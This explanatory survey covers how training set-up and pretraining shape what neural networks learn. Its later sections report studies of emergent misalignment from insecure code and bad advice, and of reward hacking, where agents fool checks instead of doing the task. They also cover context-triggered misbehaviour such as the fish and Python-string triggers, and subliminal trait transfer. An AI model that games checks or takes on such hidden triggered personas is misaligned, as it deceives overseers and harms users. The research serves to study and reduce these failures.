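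Training two language models until they are equally good doesn't guarantee that they behave alike, since models with equal exam scores could still write very differently. But if both models get close enough to the lowest possible loss, their next-word predictions must be similar on average. If a model's average cross-entropy is within 0.02 nats of the lowest possible value, Pinsker's inequality implies that its probability for any given next word is off by at most 0.1 on average. Two such models can therefore differ by at most 0.2 on average, though they could still disagree completely on rare passages. Nobody knows how close real language models are to the lowest possible loss.

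### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. The term covers several properties, which they suspect are correlated but do not prove to be:

- Seed variation is how much the final models differ when only the random seed changes.
- Set-up sensitivity is how much they differ when, for example, two laboratories follow the same general approach but implement the details differently.
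- Circuit survival is whether the circuits that a network forms early in training are still in use at the end.

A network's final program can depend on the random seed even if its early circuits don't survive training. In modular addition, training removes the circuits that memorised answers early on, but the frequencies in the finished program still depend on the seed.

If path dependence is low, we can predict what a network will learn by comparing the possible finished solutions on some fixed measure, such as description length. If it is high, we have to work out which circuits form first, because an early circuit can stop a later one from forming. In the colour-and-shape classifier, for example, once the weight on colour is large enough to give the right score, the error is zero, so the weight on shape stops growing.

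Agreement between seeds does not show that a result is robust to small changes in the set-up. One critic demonstrated this with a two-layer ReLU network, 500 neurons wide, on a toy dataset. Without a penalty on its weights, the network learned one boundary between the classes. When the critic applied an L1 penalty for about 100 steps and then switched it off, the network learned a different boundary, which persisted for at least 5,000 more steps.

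The critic's general point is that a small intervention can produce a very rare outcome. Suppose that all but one in 10^15 random starts lead to the same solution. Nobody would find the exception by trying new seeds. But singling out an event that rare takes only about 50 bits, since 2^50 is about 10^15, and a hundred steps with a different loss can easily supply that much. Another participant agreed that such interventions probably work but wouldn't call this path dependence, because the path makes no difference among runs of the original set-up.

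Part of this disagreement is about words. Changing the seed draws another sample from P(f | T) for the same training set-up T, while the nudge changes T itself. Betker's original claim is true only if P(f | T) is the same for all set-ups that share a dataset, so agreement between seeds is not enough to support it.

### Forgetting the starting weights

*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* tests how much the scale of a network's random starting weights affects its test accuracy. It trains ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 photographs, with starting weights at 25 scales, the largest 25 times the smallest. The table shows the gap in test accuracy between the best and worst scales, after averaging over seeds, for batches of 128 images.

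| Training procedure | Gap in test accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SGD, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| AdamW (Adam with a separate weight decay) | 4.7 |
| Muon | 4.0 |
| SGD, standard recipe | 0.0 |

With low-rate SGD, test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, although training accuracy was at least 99.5% at every scale. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 barely changed the gap. The standard recipe uses a learning rate 100 times higher, along with momentum, weight decay and randomly altered copies of the images. It removed the gap and gave the highest test accuracy in the study, 94.2%.

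The starting scale of the weights can persist through training. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and has to return the input unchanged, so ab must equal 1. Under gradient descent with very small steps, a² − b² never changes. Training from a = 2 and b = 0 therefore ends near a = 2.06 and b = 0.49, while training from two equal positive weights ends with both at 1.

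Weight decay of strength λ multiplies a² − b² by e^(−2λt), where t is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In two of the ResNet-9 experiments, λt was about 0.94 and 4.7, ignoring the gradual lowering of the learning rate. With these values, the two-weight network would keep 15% and less than 0.01% of the original difference. The corresponding accuracy gaps in the ResNet-9 experiments were 17.4 points and under 1 point. So how much a network forgets depends on the total regularisation it has received, and the number of passes through the data is a poor measure of that.

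The paper concludes that the simplicity bias that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the parameter-function map that Mingard and colleagues emphasise. The experiment only partly supports this, because its networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs to a standard size. Multiplying the weights of such a layer by 25 leaves its function almost unchanged but makes each SGD step about 625 times smaller relative to the weights. Much of the gap may therefore come from an extremely low effective learning rate rather than a different initial bias over functions.

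The gap also measures only accuracy on familiar kinds of image, so a gap of zero doesn't mean the networks learned the same function.

### Language models trained from different seeds

McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning. On ordinary held-out examples, their accuracies were all between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then used a diagnostic set to check whether the models relied on shared words instead of sentence structure. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On sentence pairs of this kind, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

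As in the red-square example, the training data barely separates the two rules, because those of its sentences that share most of their words usually agree in meaning.

Newer studies repeat all of pretraining. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal et al., 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs, with ten seeds for each of five model sizes up to 410 million weights. Most runs followed much the same course, but a few were outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer et al., 2025) measured how much next-word probabilities differed between models with different seeds at each stage of training. The models quickly became more alike, then sharply diverged, then slowly converged again. Larger models converged again faster, and the smallest never did. Predictions were more alike for common words and grammatical words than for rare words and content words.

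This is roughly what Betker's narrower claim predicts, including the condition that the models be large enough. But *SeedPrints* (Tong et al., 2026) found that random starting weights give a language model slight preferences for certain tokens, and that these preferences persist through training clearly enough to identify the seed.

There is also some evidence that separate runs build the same parts. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post pointed to induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. They form suddenly at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes and architectures. In the commenter's experience, though, the timing is very sensitive to how the model represents token positions.

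### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known case for convergence comes from comparing models trained on entirely different data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks with different data, architectures and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the things outside. Pictures and text correspond to the shadows, and the world to the things that cast them.

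This goes further than Betker's claim because it predicts that models will agree even when their datasets differ. If it were fully true, the choice of dataset would eventually stop mattering too. But it is also more limited, because it concerns only a model's representations (the lists of numbers that a layer produces for each input), not its outputs or the steps it takes.

The numbers in two models' representations can't be compared directly, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each model places close together. They took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score for a pair of models is the average share of neighbours they have in common. For example, with three neighbours instead of ten, if the vision model places a photograph of a dog closest to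 a wolf, a fox and a cat, and the language model places its caption closest to a wolf, a cat and a bone, the score for that item is 2/3. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 items.

Better language models tended to score higher on similarity to vision models. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on many tasks had similar representations, while the weak ones differed from the strong ones and from each other. But the highest score between a language model and a vision model was only 0.16 out of 1, which means they shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

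"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and a simplicity bias favours the simpler of the representations that remain. The paper also proves convergence for an idealised learner that judges whether two observations occurred close together in time. The similarity it learns for a pair is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the ratio between how often the pair occurs together and how often it would by chance. If rain and umbrellas each appear in 10% of moments, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they actually appear together in 5%, the similarity is log 5, or about 1.6, ignoring the constant, whether the observations are pictures or words.

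The proof assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one description, and that neither loses any information. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are hard to convey in a picture. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a related theorem for models that learn from pairs of related observations. If two kinds of data depict the same world, and their pairs relate the same states of it, the two models learn the same representation up to a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. An encoder with 109 million weights, trained this way, aligned with vision better than language models with 70 billion weights. This suggests that the training objective strongly influences how similar the representations become.

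### Retests of the hypothesis

Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four researchers who proposed the hypothesis, thinks they are wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), he notes that the Wikipedia images and captions were chosen to contain very similar information, unlike most data. Phillip Isola, the senior author, answers that cases where models converge have more explanatory power than cases where they don't. In several retests in 2026, researchers tried to measure how far models converge.

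*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike merely because they are larger. Some similarity scores rise with the width of a layer even for unrelated representations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 40-layer models have 1,600. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times, recalculated the best match each time, and counted only the similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from measures of overall structure, but the models' representations still matched in which items were neighbours.

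Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that even this agreement is coarse. In a set of only 1,024 items, a picture's nearest neighbour is often only vaguely related to it, and two models can agree because the set contains no closer match. Given millions of items, a vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while a language model picks a caption about the same make of car. For one such pair of models, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. On the larger collections, the overlap was still between 0.35 and 0.62 for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models.

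When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable as the collection grew, so the models do share broad categories. Across 55 language models, the trend for more capable models to align better with vision did not continue among the newer ones when capability was measured by reasoning tests. It partly continued on two tests of language prediction and common sense. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. It also finds, as Koepke and colleagues did, that alignment between vision and language remains well below alignment between models of the same kind.

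Two later papers disagree about whether models converge in overall structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) links all the items in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network that connects them. It finds convergence in these trees as well as among neighbours, but much less in the actual distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that about 88% of the shared connections link an item to its nearest neighbour, so comparing the trees mostly repeats the neighbour test.

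Shi and colleagues also question the correction for model size. For one family of language models, the correction changed the trend in similarity from 0.68 (increasing) to −0.85 (decreasing). When they compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the correction did not reverse the trend. They conclude that the studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others, and that whether overall structure converges remains an open question.

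Separately trained models that learn from the same kind of data organise it in very similar ways, even in detail. The most useful evidence is a baseline comparison by Koepke and colleagues, who measured how closely models agree when they rank all pairs of a set of ImageNet photographs by similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Vision models from different families scored about 0.82. Six language models, given descriptions of the photographs, scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on pairs within the same category.

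### Same picture, different internals

Similar representations still don't imply similar programs, because knowing which inputs a network represents similarly doesn't reveal how it computes anything from them. Even identical outputs wouldn't show that two networks run the same program. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so comparing two finished pictures comes close to comparing the full functions.

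Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose images they liked and the site produced mutated versions. One lineage led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues used SGD to train a network with the same architecture to draw that skull, and the trained network produced almost the same image.

Because the inputs are positions, each hidden neuron's activity can also be shown as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures showed orderly, largely symmetrical parts, and changing a single weight could alter one feature, such as how far the mouth opened, and still leave a recognisable skull. The network trained with SGD built its symmetrical skull from irregular fragments, and changing its weights tended to distort the whole image. Kumar and colleagues call this second kind of organisation fractured and entangled.

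This is a clear case of two different programs computing the same function. But one skull network came from a long series of human choices among mutated images, with no target picture, and the other came from gradient descent towards a fixed target. The comparison therefore shows that how a network arrives at a function can change its program, but not how much programs vary between ordinary runs of SGD that differ only in random seed. The networks are also tiny, and nobody knows how far the contrast extends to large models.

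### Cheating rates in deployed models

Deployed models can differ greatly in important behaviour. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent gets a good score without doing its assigned task. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of cases, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

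IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from a second test, CheatBench, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate, at 11%, while Gemini and DeepSeek models reached 75% and Grok 78%. The rates differ from those in the first test and depend heavily on the choice of tasks, but the large difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok appears in both.

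Neither comparison can show which part of training causes the differences, because the companies use different data, architectures, model sizes, optimisers and post-training. Post-training is the stage after pretraining in which a company teaches a model to follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that score well. Gray Swan explains in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that when rewards depend on a check, training can teach a model to satisfy the check and leave the real work undone. Two companies could therefore start from the same pretrained model and end up with one model that cheats often and one that doesn't, if one company's checks are easier to fool.

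OpenAI's models took the four lowest places on Gray Swan's test, and the two Claude models came next with equal rates. This grouping hints that seeds weren't the main cause of the differences, because they would probably have scattered each company's models more widely. But models from one company tend to share data, code and post-training methods, and we can't tell from the ranking which of these caused the grouping. Separating their effects would take an experiment that puts copies of one pretrained model through different kinds of post-training, with several seeds for each.

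Reinforcement learning also complicates Betker's claim because the dataset is no longer fixed. The model generates its own attempts and learns from the ones that earn rewards. If it happens to find a way to fool a check early on, it will use that method more often, and later training will reinforce it further. An OpenAI employee has said that repeating reinforcement learning with the same data and a new seed gives a model a slightly different personality. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that even typical behaviour can vary with the seed when training includes reinforcement learning.

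### How far separate runs agree

With the same data and a well-tuned training recipe, separate runs usually reach nearly the same loss and nearly the same accuracy on inputs similar to the training data. The exceptions are runs with badly tuned recipes, such as SGD with a very low learning rate, and occasional outliers.

Typical behaviour also seems to depend mostly on the data, at least in large pretrained models built from similar components. Betker's narrower claim is therefore plausible for pretraining, though less plausible for rare words and passages. Reinforcement learning may weaken it further.

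Separate training runs do not always behave the same way on inputs outside the training distribution. The networks in the colour experiment relied on colour rather than shape with nearly every seed, whereas copies of BERT with almost equal test scores ranged from always failing a grammatical test to passing it two times in three. In both cases the data left either choice open, and only in the colour experiment did the rest of the set-up determine which one the networks learned. To find out whether runs will agree on a new kind of input, researchers need to test them on that kind of input, with small changes to the set-up as well as new seeds.

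The evidence supports only partial convergence between the internal programs that separate training runs learn. Models trained on the same kind of data group their inputs in similar ways, and some parts, such as induction heads, recur across models. But networks with the same outputs can compute them differently, so the claim that "the dataset determines everything" is false for internal programs. Few networks are understood well enough for anyone to say how often such differences occur.

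## How earlier training decides what a language model learns from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, usually on a far smaller dataset than the one used for pretraining. The starting weights already encode whatever helped the model predict text, including facts, styles and kinds of speaker. These weights make some changes easy and others hard, so pretraining acts as an inductive bias for fine-tuning.

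Suppose that fine-tuning has to shift a model's coding by 1 unit. It can strengthen a general trait, such as indifference to harm, by an amount t, a habit specific to coding by an amount s, or both. Pretraining has connected the trait strongly to coding, so the total shift is 3t + s. Starting from t = s = 0, gradient descent moves in the direction (3, 1) and stops at t = 0.3 and s = 0.1, so the trait accounts for 0.9 of the shift. If the trait influences answers about money or politics just as strongly, those shift by 0.9 too, although the dataset contained only code. Changing only the habit (s = 1) would fit the data equally well without changing the other answers, but that solution is about three times as far from the starting weights.

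### Broad misalignment from insecure code

Betley and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a shift of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

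The size of the effect depends on the questions and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked because they had given interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights.

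Two control datasets appeared to remove the broad misalignment. One paired the same kind of request with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The second control is more informative because the model learned to produce the same code as it did from the original dataset. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the flaws without implying bad intentions.

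*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that that control, the teaching data, can also cause misalignment. GPT-4.1 trained on this data showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the same questions were given a classroom framing like the one in the training data. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the framing. In GPT-4o, only 0.3% of answers were misaligned with the classroom framing.

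Training a model on wrong advice can make it broadly misaligned, as training on insecure code can. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, and every dataset had this effect. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

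Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers. This is stronger evidence that the broad trait comes from earlier training. A written answer gives the model hundreds of words to imitate, which might contain traces of bad intent. A reward is a single number, which contains too little information to describe a malicious character, so most of that description must already be in the model.

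### How general the effect is

Many models don't show the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, each with two random seeds, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned with both seeds. A 70-billion-weight Llama model did so with only one seed. Schreiber and Goldstein propose that size matters, because both of the consistently affected models had more than 200 billion weights. But the original study found the effect in a 32-billion-weight model, and Wang and colleagues mention other research that got 40% misaligned answers from a 14-billion-weight model. Any size threshold must therefore depend on the data and the model family.

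Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of each model during fine-tuning. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before they could detect any misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have kept at least 90% of the task and avoided the misalignment. They conclude that the misalignment comes from training for too long.

This timing is hard to reconcile with the two-weight example, in which the general trait grows from the first step and three times as fast as the coding habit. The trait may grow early but change the model's answers only after it passes some threshold. An early-stopped model also counts as safe here if its misalignment is not statistically significant, so a small shift could go unnoticed. Measurements inside GPT-4o give some support to the threshold explanation.

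### Persona features

Wang and colleagues looked for the trait itself in GPT-4o's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had learned 2.1 million features from pretraining text. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then tested what each feature did by adding it to the model's activity or subtracting it.

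Ten features had a strong influence on misalignment. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Adding it to ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers in the style of a cartoon villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other features respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice. After training on wrong answers, the reasoning models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had a "bad boy" persona.

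The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. This result comes from comparing different datasets, not different moments in one training run, but it shows that the trait can shift well before the change is visible in the answers.

Another finding suggests that fine-tuning strengthens an existing trait rather than building a new one. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs and reduced its misalignment to 0.1% by fine-tuning it on about 120 secure ones. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence about where such traits come from. It extracts directions for personality traits from early pretraining checkpoints, and these directions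 still steer the fully trained model.

Different datasets activated different mixtures of the ten features and led to different behaviour, which suggests that no single feature controls misalignment. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice.

### Harmless data with large effects

In December 2025, Betley and colleagues followed up with data that contained nothing harmful. One dataset mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in the same unusual format. Dubiński and colleagues report that when questions used that format, GPT-4.1 trained on this data said its name was Hitler in 31% of replies and gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions. Without the format,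 it behaved normally.

*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes another experiment, in which GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned to name bird species using old names from the work of the 19th-century naturalist John James Audubon and took on a broad 19th-century persona. An open-weight model showed a much weaker version of the effect, and Qwen3-8B showed no significant effect. The data was the same, so the difference must come from the models or from how they were fine-tuned. One plausible explanation is that a model must already strongly associate the old bird names with a period of history for fine-tuning to have this effect.

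It is harder to explain why training on unpopular preferences should lead to misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express such preferences, including a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became more misaligned in general, while a model trained on popular preferences did not. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model treats the odd answers as a sign of ill will. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it would be hard to predict which other harmless oddities would have the same effect.

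### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a model's existing associations determine what it learns, it should learn something different from the same answers when their context changes. Inoculation prompting uses this idea. It adds an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, then leaves that instruction out after training.

Tan and colleagues showed that a model is less likely to learn a habit from fine-tuning if the training prompts ask for it. They trained a model on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals, and it learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model answered in English after training, often still in capitals. When the added instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals. They then added "You are a malicious,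 evil assistant" to the prompts in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one of insecure code, and misalignment fell sharply on all three. Schreiber and Goldstein report that it fell from about 20% to about 3% for GPT-4.1-mini.

In the two-weight example, suppose the instruction alone produces 0.8 of the required shift. The weights then have to supply only 0.2, so the trait grows to 0.06 instead of 0.3, and unrelated answers shift by 0.18 instead of 0.9. In general, gradient descent changes the weights only to the extent that the model's outputs are wrong, and the instruction makes them less wrong before any weights change.

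*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), a separate paper on the same method, reports evidence for this in four settings. The more strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it tended to protect against learning it, though the correlation was noisy. Tan and colleagues showed that a prompt that mentioned writing code but not the flaws gave no protection. They also taught a small model invented associations, such as that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals. A prompt that relied on such an association worked only if an earlier round of fine-tuning had taught it to the model, so the earlier round determined what the model learned from the next.

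This explanation is incomplete. It implies that the inoculated models should also write less insecure code without the instruction, but they kept writing it. Tan and colleagues suggest this happened because the instruction described malice in general, so it accounted for the broad trait better than for the specific flaws in the code.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reinforcement learning in a production environment, where models had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that telling the model during training that cheating was allowed substantially reduced the wider misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which models became more misaligned when they began to cheat. Models trained with an instruction that presented cheating as acceptable also learned to cheat, but their misalignment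 scores were about the same as those of models that never cheated. The instruction changed what else the models learned when they were rewarded for cheating.

*Shallow Beliefs* also tried teaching the same idea through documents stating that cheating is compatible with being a well-behaved assistant. The model came to express this belief and defended it in debate, but the belief did not prevent the misalignment. Apparently, the harmless interpretation has to be in the prompt while the model learns.

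### Misalignment that depends on context

Inoculation may partly move the bad behaviour to different prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the Hitler data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no instruction at test time, nine of the ten largely stopped calling themselves Hitler. With the training instruction restored, those nine called themselves Hitler almost every time, far above the original 31%. Some did so even when the prompt was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning but many of the same words.

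Diluting the data has a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the data. In another dataset, recipes contained poison only if they contained fish. A model trained on these recipes gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

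As with the classifier that had seen only red circles and green squares, more than one rule fits these models' training data. Harmless examples rule out "behave badly everywhere", but "behave badly when the topic is fish" still fits all the data. This may also explain why Wang and colleagues did find misalignment on ordinary questions with a mix of 75% insecure and 25% secure code. Their good and bad examples answered the same kind of request, so the model could not use context to tell them apart.

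Later training on good examples removes most, but not all, of the misalignment caused by earlier training. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. Under the coding prompt, the rate was about ten times higher, though still very low at 0.41%. Inoculation works better when the model learns from its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one test that repeated the training instruction, GPT-4.1 gave 11.6% misaligned answers after training on its own outputs, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's.

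### Pretraining text about AI

If fine-tuning draws on characters from pretraining, what pretraining text says about AI systems could affect how an assistant behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. They had written the synthetic documents to match some of the test scenarios, and kept the other scenarios separate.

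| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, scenarios with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents, AI behaves badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents, AI behaves well | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, which carried over to scenarios they did not cover. The evidence that negative text does harm is weaker. Random guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% could reflect near-random answers as much as an expectation that AI behaves badly. The extra negative documents also made no difference on the separate scenarios. The improvement from removing discussion of AI is better evidence that ordinary text has some bad influence.

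All four models then went through identical post-training. When a prompt told them to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with positive documents chose misaligned actions 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. The model trained with negative documents also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, perhaps because post-training can more easily suppress behaviour that a model represents clearly. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding positive documents only near the end of pretraining.

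Because pretraining is expensive, Tice and colleagues used only one seed for each kind of text. They tested the models by having them choose between two written options, which is very different from acting. The positive documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment when they later fine-tuned the models on narrow harmful data. A better starting point therefore changes the assistant's default choices, but not necessarily how the model generalises from new examples.

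### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is a clear case of different models learning different things from the same data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. The preference transferred reliably only when the teacher and student came from the same starting model.

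Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting model matters. Let teacher and student share the starting weights θ. The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss L, such as one that rewards talk of cats, which moves its weights in the direction d = −∇L. On any input, its outputs then change by an amount proportional to Jd, where J holds the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. The student takes a small step to imitate those outputs under squared error. Its step is proportional to JᵀJd, so its effect on the teacher's loss is

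change in L ≈ −c |Jd|²,

where c is a small positive number. A square can't be negative, so imitating the teacher lowers the student's loss on the cat objective, or leaves it unchanged if the teacher's outputs on these inputs did not move. The inputs can be about anything.

A model with two weights that outputs w₁a + w₂b gives a numerical example of the same effect. Let the input (1, 0) stand for the question about cats and (1, 2) for a list of numbers. Teacher and student both start with weights (0, 0), and the teacher's training moves its weights to (1, 0), so it outputs 1 for both inputs. The student is trained only on the list of numbers, with the target 1. Gradient descent moves its weights to (0.2, 0.4), and its answer to the cat question rises from 0 to 0.2. A student that starts at (0, 1) initially outputs 2 for the same list, so training it to output 1 moves its weights to (−0.2,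 0.6). Its answer to the cat question falls from 0 to −0.2.

The two students learned from exactly the same data but moved in opposite directions, because the effect of an example depends on how the model's current outputs differ from it. This contradicts Betker's claim that the dataset determines everything. Even if the claim holds for pretraining, it fails when a model that has already learned a great deal is fine-tuned on a small dataset.

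The theorem covers one small step and guarantees only a direction, so it leaves open how large the effect is in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect to be fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. Before fine-tuning, their Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so in 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when they removed the default system prompt at test time, which cut the rank 32 figure to 12.9%.

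*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that some of the transfer of traits from teacher to student depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would have chosen different tokens, and that hiding those positions from the student mostly prevents it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent evidence that traits can transfer even when the teacher and student start from different models, if the training questions cover a wide range of topics. The ordinary meaning of such data may convey the trait, so any model could learn it.

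A student also sometimes develops a preference that is similar to its teacher's but not identical. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how data from a teacher with one preference changed a student's other preferences. They found that related traits formed clusters. The shifts were broad and shared early in training and became more specific later.

### Training as a choice among characters

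Many of these results fit the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues (2026), which *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises. In this model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many humans, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, insecure code is evidence about which character is writing. The same code selects different characters depending on the request, because a malicious character would write it unprompted but a teacher would write it for a class. *Story Imprinting* also supports this view with the finding that assistants fine-tuned on third-person stories about humans absorb traits from characters who resemble them, although the stories never describe the assistant.

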